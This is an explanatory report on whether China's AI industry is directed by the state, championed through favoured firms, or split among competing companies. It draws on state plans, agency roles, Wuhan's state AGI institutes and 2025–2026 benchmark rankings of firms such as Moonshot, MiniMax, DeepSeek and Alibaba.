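# Is China's AI development centralised under one state champion or spread across competing firms?

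## What would count as centralised, and how the Chinese state relates to AI firms

Developers in China and the United States build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Chinese developers include large internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and younger firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The ruling Communist Party has treated AI as a national priority since 2017, and it has many ways to influence these companies: government agencies write the rules, state bodies hold shares in some firms, and local governments provide subsidies. Some observers see a single state effort carried out through several companies, others see an unusually competitive market, and a few have forecast that the government will merge the leading firms into one.

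The disagreement matters for forecasts of a US-China race, which tend to treat China as a single competitor. That is right only if someone can put the country's chips and researchers behind one model. If a dozen firms divide them up, the strongest Chinese competitor is a company with a fraction of the national total.

The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the restrictions again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). A chip shortage probably hurts a divided industry more than a centralised one, at least in the race for the most capable model, because a merged project could devote every remaining chip to one system, while separate firms would each run short.

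A foreign government would also need to know whom to negotiate with. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later EconoTimes noted that no public statement named the people who would staff the channel (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent added that they wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's armed forces would have to carry this out, and the civilian agencies that regulate AI do not command them.

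Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the right counterpart is a different agency for nearly every topic. China sent six bodies to the first round of government AI talks in 2024. He also writes that officials with experience of talking to Americans often lack power at home, and that powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to talk. If China had a single merged project, a foreign government would at least know whom to approach.

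### Direction, championing and merger

Much of the argument comes from using "centralised" for three different arrangements.

State direction means that the government sets goals for an industry and steers firms towards them. In October 2026, the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines that called for breakthroughs in core AI technology and a larger supply of computing power. They invoked the "new nationwide system", the current version of an older Chinese idea (*juguo tizhi*, the whole-nation system) of concentrating national resources on one strategic goal. According to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*, the leadership also used the guidelines to tell officials to avoid "swarm-like" rushes into high technology and said that it would hold them responsible for major losses from blind investment. These warnings suggest that the leadership is trying to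 steer many separate efforts rather than running a single project.

State championing goes further, with the government picking particular firms and favouring them with money, contracts or protection. China's science ministry has given the title of "national champion" to fifteen AI companies since 2017, each with its own field, so the English phrase is misleading here if it suggests one winner per country. Not all the favoured firms come from official lists. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and attributes its valuation to its standing as a champion and to an expectation that the state will underwrite it. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, says more broadly that China increasingly treats start-ups as a means of upgrading its industry. Both descriptions could be true even if the firms are bitter rivals.

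In a merged project, formerly separate firms stop competing and pool their researchers, computing power and models in one organisation. No firm can decide by itself what to train next or when to release it, though the company names might survive as brands.

China's 5G industry shows that a state can direct an industry without merging its firms into one project. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, count 5G mobile networks among the successes of state-led development. The government set the goal and backed the industry without needing to combine Huawei and ZTE, the two competing companies that supplied the equipment. Singer and Sheehan add that this success shaped how the leadership approached AI in 2017, when officials still thought of AI as a set of applications such as face and speech recognition. The comparison with AI is limited because training a leading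 model, unlike building network equipment, requires a scarce stock of chips in one place.

State direction can coexist with a less concentrated industry. The draft report *China's AI Policies* (2026) contrasts the US industry, which has a concentrated technological stack, with the Chinese one, where the central government does more to coordinate a more distributed set of actors. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) describes a similar mixture using an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and calls the result "managed pluralism". In her account, the state is most involved in electricity, data centres and chips, and firms compete on top of that infrastructure. This is a useful picture, but the slogan alone does not establish how independent the firms are, because a government that provides infrastructure can also cut off access to it.

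### Compute, training and open weights

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means finding good values for these numbers. The developer repeatedly runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After training, the model can answer users' requests, which is called inference.

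Both stages use compute, meaning computing power. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and the US company Nvidia makes the best-known ones. For scale, the export rules that the Chinese government drafted in October 2026 include a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) takes this figure from press reports. One Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten thousand of them at full speed would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold. Real training runs take longer because chips sit idle some of the time until data or other chips' results arrive.

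This arithmetic is also the best technical reason to merge. Two firms with ten thousand chips each can train one such model apiece in those 116 days. If they pooled the chips, they could train a single model with twice the compute in the same time, provided the chips were close enough together to work as a single machine. But they would then have one attempt at a good model instead of two.

Developers also choose how to release their models. Users of a proprietary model send requests through the company's website or programming interface and never receive the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and adapt them within the terms of the licence. Shivam notes that an open-weight release does not necessarily include the training data, or unlimited rights to change and redistribute the model. DeepSeek,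 Alibaba and Moonshot AI all publish open-weight models.

Open weights complicate the question of centralisation because they already give Chinese developers some of what they would gain by pooling their work in a merged project. A firm that downloads a rival's model gets much of the benefit of the rival's training run without a merger or a government order. Singer and Sheehan similarly argue that it would make no economic sense for each province to train its own leading model, but that a good open model lets provinces build local applications cheaply.

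### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the arrangements apart.

1. Who owns and funds the firms? In a merged project, one owner controls all the laboratories and the money comes out of one budget. Separate founders, investors and stock-market listings are evidence against it. Small state holdings fall in between, and much depends on the rights that come with them.
2. Who controls compute and data? A government can build data centres and rent them to anyone who pays, and that is direction. If an official can take chips from one laboratory and give them to another, the laboratories have lost most of their independence.
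3. Who decides what firms research, share and release? A regulator who can block a product is not yet a manager who picks the next research project. The October 2026 draft shows where the line gets blurry: it would restrict overseas transfers of model weights and source code above certain thresholds, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) explains. A government that licenses such transfers takes part in the release decision, but it does not design the model.
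4. Does the leadership want to merge the firms? The evidence here is speeches, plans, and what officials do when competition gets expensive or embarrassing. It is the weakest kind of evidence, because leaders have reasons to keep such a plan secret and can change their minds.

The answers about compute and decisions should weigh most because they come closest to showing how independent a firm is in practice. Ownership can mislead, because the state may own most of a company and leave its managers alone, or own one per cent and hold a veto.

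Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, sort the state's dealings with private AI firms by its role as investor, regulator or buyer. They argue that in each role the state relies more on minority stakes, incentives and contracts than on command, though they grant that the common picture of a centralised, top-down model has "a grain of truth". They worked from company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, and acknowledge that such sources do not reveal every channel of state influence. Their study is therefore good evidence about formal arrangements, but weaker evidence about informal influence, such as a phone call from a Party official.

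### Who does what

At the top, the Communist Party's Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee, led by Xi Jinping, set the overall direction. Sheehan says real political power lies with the Party because state agencies either report to Party bodies or have Party committees inside them. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the direction into national plans, including the 2017 AI development plan and the 2025 "AI+" initiative, which is meant to spread AI through the rest of the economy.

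Agencies below the top leadership handle day-to-day policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, leads the work on AI+. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it has apparently also coordinated AI policy across the ministries, though the leadership never announced this role and Sheehan could not confirm how it works. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI and much of the technical work on standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI, and developers must register their models with it and have them tested. The CAC has a short reporting line to the top because it serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The Ministry of Science and Technology plans and funds research.

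No agency has held the lead for long. In Singer and Sheehan's history, the science ministry led from 2017 to early 2020, the CAC dominated during the crackdown on technology companies that followed, and the NDRC gained influence when the leadership wanted growth again. The agencies often act together. Trivium China, a research firm, reported in May 2026 that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT had jointly issued the groundwork for rules on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* calls the system "fragmented by design" and argues that Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders rather than put all of AI under one chain of command. This is evidence against a merged project already existing, since one would need a single state authority in charge. It is weaker evidence about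 the future, because the same leadership could appoint such an authority.

Local governments compete with one another and provide much of the practical help, such as subsidies, tax breaks, grants and technology parks. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, more than thirty provincial governments are funding rival AI champions, sometimes firms based in other provinces, and this often conflicts with national priorities. Mainland China has thirty-one provincial-level governments, so the claim covers practically all of them, though it surely holds more strongly for rich provinces than for poor ones.

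State-owned enterprises matter mostly for the infrastructure AI depends on, such as telecom networks and electricity. In October 2026 the government added one for data, the China National Data Group. It is the hundredth state-owned enterprise under direct central administration, according to *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* in the state newspaper Global Times. SASAC, the agency that manages the central state's company holdings, acts as its investor. The new company handles commercial operations, while the National Data Administration, a separate body under the NDRC, remains responsible for data policy, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*.

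The private platform companies, among them Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, run shopping, messaging, search and video services, and can fund AI from those businesses. Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) are younger, and AI is their main business. State-backed institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do research and in some cases test models for dangerous abilities. The institutes have expertise but, as Asia Society stresses, no formal authority to negotiate for the government.

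Of the three positions people take on China's AI industry, two differ partly in emphasis, because state direction and competition between firms can coexist, and the third is a forecast. The first, close to the title of American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, is that the state directs the sector, with the Party setting the goals and firms and provinces carrying out a national programme. The second is that many firms compete in earnest to build China's AI, and that the central government can steer the contest but does not run it. The third comes from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group. In that scenario, the competition ends in mid-2026, when the government merges the country's AI research around a fictional company, DeepCent.

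## The case that the state directs China's AI development

People who hold this view argue that the Party made AI a national goal before DeepSeek or Moonshot AI existed, set dates for reaching it, and gave every ministry and province part of the work. On this view, the state directs AI development even if officials don't design models, because firms can choose only how to serve a goal the Party set. The State Council expressed this idea in its 2017 AI plan, which lists among its principles the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings".

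Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), three analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), make the most ambitious version of this case in *Wuhan's AI Development*. They call artificial general intelligence (AGI) "China's national goal" and argue that state institutes are pursuing it by their own route, alongside the companies. They define AGI as intelligence that matches or exceeds human skill at most cognitive tasks. If they are right, counting only the competing firms misses the part of the effort that the state runs itself.

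### The 2017 plan

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the best AI abroad by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, which implies growth of about a fifth every year for a decade.

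Most of the plan's firm instructions were for government bodies. A leading group on science reform would coordinate the plan, and the Ministry of Science and Technology would open an office to carry it out. Departments had to break the plan into tasks, name a unit responsible for each, set a timetable and submit to annual and mid-term reviews. The "1 + N" formula for research combined one new national mega-project on basic theory and shared technology with the many existing state research programmes, from chips to brain science, which now had to include AI. The plan also covered the armed forces, which would exchange AI technology with civilian laboratories and firms.

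The demands on companies were much looser. Under a principle headed "Market-Dominant", the State Council let companies choose their technical routes and take the main role in setting product standards, while the government kept responsibility for planning, policy support, security and regulation. It also wanted the market to dominate funding. This fits poorly with a command plan, but it is compatible with a government that sets the goals and lets firms decide how to reach them.

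The July 2017 plan lists eight key technologies, including swarm intelligence and virtual-reality modelling, with natural language processing last. It does not name large language models, the technology on which DeepSeek and Moonshot compete, because such models hardly existed at the time. The plan probably explains much more about the money and official attention that AI received in China than about the particular kind of AI at which Chinese firms later did well.

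Even the growth in funding is hard to attribute to the plan. Singer and Sheehan report that China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, and they treat the plan as a catalyst that redirected existing government venture funds towards AI. But the plan came out halfway through 2017, so some of that year's deals must have preceded it.

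The industry ministry, MIIT, followed in December 2017 with an action plan for 2018 to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* notes that this one contained concrete metrics for progress. According to South China Morning Post's *China to boost its ‘national team’*, MIIT also planned to choose up to three companies in each of 17 priority areas and give them "great support and promotion". The programme could therefore have up to 51 favoured places.

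### What became of the national AI team

The science ministry had already begun picking firms itself. South China Morning Post's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’* reported that in November 2017 the ministry named four companies to what the press called a national team and assigned each a field. SenseTime joined in 2018, and ten more companies followed in August 2019. Zhao's *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform* (2019) and EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI* list the same ten.

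| Date | Companies and their fields |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | Baidu (self-driving), Alibaba (city management), Tencent (medical imaging), iFlytek (speech) |
| 2018 | SenseTime (computer vision) |
| August 2019 | Huawei (basic software and hardware), Hikvision (video sensing), Yitu (vision computing), Megvii (image sensing), JD.com (supply chains), Ping An (finance), Xiaomi (smart homes), Qihoo 360 (cybersecurity), TAL Education (education), MiningLamp (marketing) |

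Each company had to build an "open innovation platform" that let smaller firms use its software, data and sometimes computing resources. In return, it received official backing and access that private firms rarely get. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) lists test areas for Baidu's vehicles, public medical data for Tencent and surveillance systems for SenseTime. iFlytek worked with the Shanghai courts on software for handling cases.

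The best evidence of how much control came with the title is the ministry's rules of August 2019, available in English as CSET's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019). Companies applied for a place, proposed their own field and paid most of the costs. Expert panels, which could include the heads of existing platforms, assessed the applications before the ministry chose. Each winner then had to send an annual report to Beijing through the provincial science department. According to CSET's introductory note, the ministry could shut a platform for any reason, but the rules list two grounds: the company can no longer carry out its duties, or the platform has "a negative effect on society". An official could interpret the second very broadly.

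The ministry wanted one platform per field, but the four fields it gave SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and Hikvision all involve getting machines to interpret images. DigiChina also found many team members competing in one another's fields, and thought the companies would probably have built such platforms without central planning. If that is right, the ministry was officially endorsing business strategies that already existed.

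Some of the chosen firms led their fields. Singer and Sheehan write that in the early 2020s SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition, and that Hikvision led in computer vision for surveillance. CloudWalk was not on the team, and the success of the others is weak evidence for the ministry's influence, because it had picked companies that were already ahead.

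Alibaba's assigned field was city management, but it has since become a leading developer of language models. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, from a German institute that studies China, credits its Qwen3 models with intensifying competition among Chinese developers. Baidu, whose field was self-driving, released a limited version of its chatbot Ernie in March 2023. Being assigned a field did not protect companies from the state. During the crackdown on technology companies, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and the government wrecked the private tutoring industry, in which TAL Education was a major company.

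DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are on none of the three lists. This is a problem for a strong version of the state-direction view, because these firms helped bring China close to the frontier in language models without the title. Their absence does not show that officials overlooked them, since all three were founded after the first list, and DeepSeek only in 2023. According to Singer and Sheehan, DeepSeek's success in early 2025 seemed to surprise the leadership, which then invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings.

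### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The government first proposed the AI+ initiative in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council turned it into a detailed policy addressed to every provincial government and ministry. The headline targets in CSET's English text, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), call for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. These targets concern the use of AI, whereas the 2017 targets concerned the industry's size and world rank.

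The state has shifted from trying to control scientific breakthroughs to trying to control how widely AI is used. A ministry can tell hospitals, schools and city offices to install software, but it cannot order a scientific breakthrough by 2027. The target is also easier to meet on paper, because the result depends on what counts as an AI agent.

The State Council promised support for chips, large computing clusters, data sets and open-source projects, and it asked universities to consider giving students course credit for open-source work. It also wanted better ways to assess the risks of state capital invested in AI. It endorsed "multi-path technology exploration" for model developers, so it did not settle on one kind of model or one developer.

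Ministries then wrote versions for their own sectors. The planning commission (the NDRC) and the National Energy Administration produced one for energy, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). The manufacturing version, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes a plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and a goal of putting three to five general-purpose large models into deep use across factories. That goal suggests that officials wanted to influence the shape of the market but did not expect a single national model.

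*Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, treats AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 roadmap. This continuity is some of the better evidence for state direction. The goal for 2030 stayed in place over eight years, even though the leading agency changed more than once and Beijing went from courting technology companies to punishing them and back again.

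China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. It is the first such plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted chip sales (DigiChina, *Forum*, 2026). The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other frontier technologies (MIT FutureTech, *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI*, 2026). Its commitments cover high-performance AI chips, the software that runs on them, and research into new model architectures and core algorithms (AI News, *China’s Five-Year Plan details the targets for AI deployment*, 2026). The outline published by Wallstreetcn (2026) calls for fully implementing AI Plus and improving the "new type of national system", another rendering of the whole-nation idea.

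Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* counted more than 50 references to AI in the draft plan, but these references don't oblige anyone to act. The table of indicators in the English version, *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030)*, is more informative. Chinese planners separate "binding" indicators, which governments must meet, from "anticipatory" ones, which they expect the economy to reach. The plan expects research spending to grow by more than 7 per cent a year and the core digital industries to rise from 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. Both indicators are anticipatory, as is the third innovation indicator, on patents. The binding indicators cover matters such as carbon emissions, grain capacity and years of schooling.

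The plan is more specific about robots. It treats embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, as an industry of the future, and the government intends to coordinate how its training environments are built. This is closer to state direction than a growth target is, because whoever builds those environments can influence what the robots practise. The same chapter also encourages "diverse technology roadmaps" for future industries.

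### The state's own route to AGI

Hannas and colleagues argue that embodied AI matters for more than factories. They say observers who focus on large language models overlook a second approach, in which AI learns by acting in an environment, somewhat as a child does, instead of from a fixed body of text. Its developers give the system a set of values, including the Party's priorities, which steer what it explores and learns. Researchers in Beijing proposed a version of this approach in 2021, and Wuhan, a large inland city, became the place to try it.

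The project began in May 2021 with research from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), technology from Huawei, and a site provided by the East Lake High-tech Development Zone, a district of Wuhan. The three partners announced a platform for artificial general intelligence that China could control without relying on foreign suppliers. CASIA, Huawei and a new local institute developed Zidong Taichu, a model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. Its third version has a claimed 100 billion parameters. By September 2024, the computing centre that hosts the model reportedly served 300 companies.

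A second group arrived in November 2022, when Peking University opened an institute in the same district. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, also founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), and his group built what it calls a large-scale social simulator. The developers use data about individuals, groups and public services to create a virtual society, whose members are assigned values and interact in a three-dimensional city. Officials can test a policy there and see its projected effects before applying it to real residents. Zhu expects it to help manage very large cities, including by monitoring how people move around. In March 2025, BIGAI's Chen Shuo described a virtual society of millions.

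The longer-term hope is that the system will help to run the city and become more capable by learning from what happens. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the project to other cities if it shows promise, since Chinese technology programmes often start with a local demonstration.

The study is persuasive evidence that state institutes have their own AGI programme. It names the organisations, the people and the sites, and in January 2025 the national science foundation included closely related simulation work in its guide for AGI research. The evidence that the programme will succeed is much weaker, because it comes mainly from descriptions by the developers, the city government and the Chinese press. Hannas and colleagues offer no independent test of the simulator. A simulator that predicts crowds or the spread of rumours could be very useful to police without being a step towards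 general intelligence.

Limited computing power is another reason for caution. The Wuhan AI Computing Center reached 400 petaflops (4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second) in September 2024. On paper that equals about 400 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed, although such figures depend on the numerical precision, which was not published with the total. At that rate the centre would need about eight years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in China's draft export threshold. Projections for all of Wuhan's centres together came to 30 exaflops for 2025, 75 times as much, but many users share those machines. Zhu's group would answer that its method needs less data and computing, as its slogan "small data, big tasks" suggests. The group may be right, but it needs results to show this.

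State laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai are doing similar work. In February 2025, sixteen researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing published a simulated society for social experiments, which they used to study, among other subjects, how inflammatory messages spread. Fudan University in Shanghai set up an institute for trustworthy embodied AI the same year. These laboratories have recently produced mostly simulators, papers and new institutes.

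The state's own research is divided too. Hannas and colleagues identify two large state-funded blocs, one around CASIA and its university and the other around Peking University, Tsinghua and BIGAI. They also describe a separate interest in brain science. The two blocs work in the same Wuhan district on different theories of how to reach AGI, and Hannas and colleagues present this variety as deliberate policy.

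### From the State Council to a city district

Wuhan also shows how local governments carry out a national plan. In 2017 the State Council asked for AI industrial parks inside existing high-tech zones, and for local trials that other places could copy. Ministries added metrics and selected companies. Singer and Sheehan describe how provinces and cities then wrote their own strategies and competed to become national AI hubs. Wuhan's East Lake was already a national high-tech zone, and by the end of 2022 it had a computing centre, two AGI institutes and a partnership with Huawei. Its CASIA-led institute had a motto about serving Wuhan first, then the province, then the country.

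The usual explanation for this eagerness is that superiors judge local officials on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A successful AI company helps with the first three, and surveillance software may help with the fourth. A mayor gets little credit if the company grows in another city. So when the central government sets a national goal, each province has a reason to want its own AI park, computing centre and firms.

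The incentive also affects how many AI companies are reported. A Wuhan industry association counted 995 "AI enterprises" in the city in 2023, and a provincial newspaper put the figure above 1,000 in October 2024. Few of them can be building advanced models. Many presumably sell AI or use it in some other business, and a city that wants to look like a hub has good reason to define "AI enterprise" broadly.

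Critics can use this evidence against the state-direction view. If planning gives dozens of governments a reason to sponsor their own companies, it increases the number of firms. MIIT's plan for up to three companies in each of 17 areas did this deliberately, and the science ministry did it less deliberately when it put four companies to work on machine vision. In October 2026, Beijing warned against "swarm-like" investment, which suggests that the leadership does not fully control the effects of its plans.

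A defender of this view can answer that duplication is wasteful but does not make the firms independent, because rival companies can serve the same government goals. In facial recognition, for example, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision competed with each other, but their products all helped the government build the surveillance systems it wanted. The government did not need to choose a single winner because it could buy from several firms.

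The example is strong because the state was a major customer and knew what it wanted to buy. Language models were different because the planners, who had made AI a priority for everyone, had not told firms which kind to build and did not know themselves. Singer and Sheehan argue that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment, and that the government responded by loosening its control so that they could catch up.

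## The case that many competing firms build China's AI

None of the fifteen titles the science ministry gave out was for general-purpose language models. The firms that now lead in them got there by competing with one another. Between November 2025 and December 2026, five Chinese firms held or shared first place among open-weight models on a widely used index. For a while in June 2026, Alibaba was ahead of all five with a closed model. The lead changed about every two months, so an official trying to back the leading firm would have had to keep switching.

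This turnover is the main evidence that the contest between the firms is real.

### Ten firms at or near the front

DeepSeek started in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In January 2025 its R1 model rivalled one of OpenAI's best at reasoning, and Nvidia's shares lost nearly 17 per cent in a day, according to MERICS. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and charges very little for access, and Asia Society finds that it has no conventional business model.

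Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models and sells access to them. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, is one of the best-known researchers to have returned from the United States. The company released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a 3-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot made by further training Kimi K3, its July model.

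Zhipu grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University and sells its GLM models, the latest of which is GLM-5.4, to developers and companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the company has postponed releases because it lost access to some advanced chips.

MiniMax was founded in 2021, became known for its video generator Hailuo, and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, according to ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA, diseñada para aprovechar los chips* (2026). On 3 December it released its M4 model, which it designed to run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba. It sells M4 by the amount of text processed, by subscription and through a coding service.

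StepFun's place in the group is the least certain. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft executive, founded the company in Shanghai in 2023. It trains its own large models, including the open-weight Step 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026. But Tom's Hardware did not include StepFun when naming China's frontier laboratories that autumn.

The other five have large businesses that can fund their AI work. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud service, and its Qwen models bring customers to both. Alibaba previewed the newest Qwen model, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026.

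ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had the most users of any Chinese AI developer when MERICS counted 168 million people using its Doubao app each month. The company released a video model, Seedance 2.5, on 31 July 2026. The comparisons below don't include its language models, so its technical rank is harder to judge than its popularity.

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, released the AI model Hy4 in November 2026. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* interprets Tencent's plan as earning money from cloud services and the WeChat ecosystem more than from the model itself. Hy4 can operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking, which would let it automate the many WeChat programs and office systems that can only be operated that way.

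The search company Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, was among the first eleven models that regulators approved in August 2023, but Baidu has since fallen behind its competitors. In November 2026 it released a low-cost model and published the weights, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Xiaomi makes phones and electric cars. The science ministry had chosen it for smart homes, but in September 2026 its language model MiMo-V2.6-Pro reached the top of the open-weight rankings.

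The start-ups are more exposed than the five larger companies. Asia Society reports that Chinese customers pay for video generation but text services earn little in China, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth. Whatever its founders think, a start-up that depends on customers abroad has a commercial reason to avoid close ties to the state.

### How close the firms are

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. It revised the index heavily on 27 October 2026, so earlier scores are not comparable with later ones. The table also includes two narrower measures. FrontierCode tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. Arena asks users to choose between anonymous answers, and the table shows its results for building web pages.

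The newest index and coding scores come from IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). The Arena scores are for 16 to 22 November and come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The scores for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's first two columns are from October and come from Artificial Analysis. The index score for the US model in the last row comes from Tom's Hardware.

| Firm | Model | Artificial Analysis index | FrontierCode | Arena, web pages |
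|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | 25% | 1683 |
| MiniMax | M4 | 47 | 33% | – |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.4 | – | 28% | – |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | 32 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | 28% | 1658 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | – | 26% | 1751 |
| Tencent | Hy4 | – | – | 1650 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | – | – | 1638 |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | – | 1824 |

A different Chinese firm or pair of firms leads each column. On the index, Moonshot and MiniMax lead DeepSeek and Zhipu's older model by 15 points, so only two firms seem to be in contention. In coding, five firms are within eight points of one another and Moonshot's Kimi comes last. Arena's general ranking is closer still, with models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu scoring between 1482 and 1488, a gap within the margin of error. The number of Chinese firms "at the frontier" could therefore be from two to six,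 depending on the test.

Competition between firms was easier to see in September 2026, when models from Xiaomi, Zhipu and Moonshot were within about three points of each other on the old index. Early that month The Code listed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 44, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 40 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 36. When Artificial Analysis launched its new index, Moonshot led by at least 14 points, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and no other Chinese open-weight model above 32. That lead, which might have suggested that China had found its champion, lasted less than six weeks, until M4 drew level. M4's developer, MiniMax, had scored 19 with its previous model.

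### How often the lead changed hands

The lead moved slowly between firms in 2024 and 2025. Alibaba's Qwen2, released in June 2024, rose to the top of the rankings for open models, according to MERICS. DeepSeek overtook it in reputation with V3 in December and R1 in January 2025. A month later, however, derivatives of Qwen seemed to fill the top ten places among open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These rankings had different rules, so they are only a rough guide to who was ahead.

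The record is better from November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking first among open-weight models. Its successor, K2.5, led in January 2026. Zhipu's GLM-5 took first place in February, as *GLM-5 Scales Up* describes, and Moonshot regained it in April with K2.6. That same week, Xiaomi released MiMo V2.5 Pro, which tied K2.6 at 54, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which scored 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

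By 16 June, DeepSeek and MiniMax were tied for first, one point ahead of Moonshot, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Moonshot retook the lead in July with Kimi K3. Zhipu had tied Moonshot by September, and Xiaomi passed both later that month. Moonshot regained the lead in October, and MiniMax tied it in December.

Some of this movement came from changes in how the models were scored. MiniMax's M3 was three points ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 7 June, but nine days later, on a revised index, the two models were equal. The turnover was also less random than a list of names suggests, because Moonshot was first or joint first in five separate periods. Moonshot came closest to being China's leading laboratory over that time, but it never kept the others out of first place for long.

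### More firms than in the United States?

MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists US and Chinese models together for 7 June 2026. Anthropic had the best US model at 61.4, and OpenAI (60.2) and Google (57.2) were within five points of it. Alibaba had the best Chinese model at 56.6, with MiniMax (54.7) and Xiaomi (53.8) within five points. Moonshot is a fourth Chinese firm in that range, based on the 54 its K2.6 model scored on the same index in April. China therefore had four firms within five points of its best model, compared with three in the United States.

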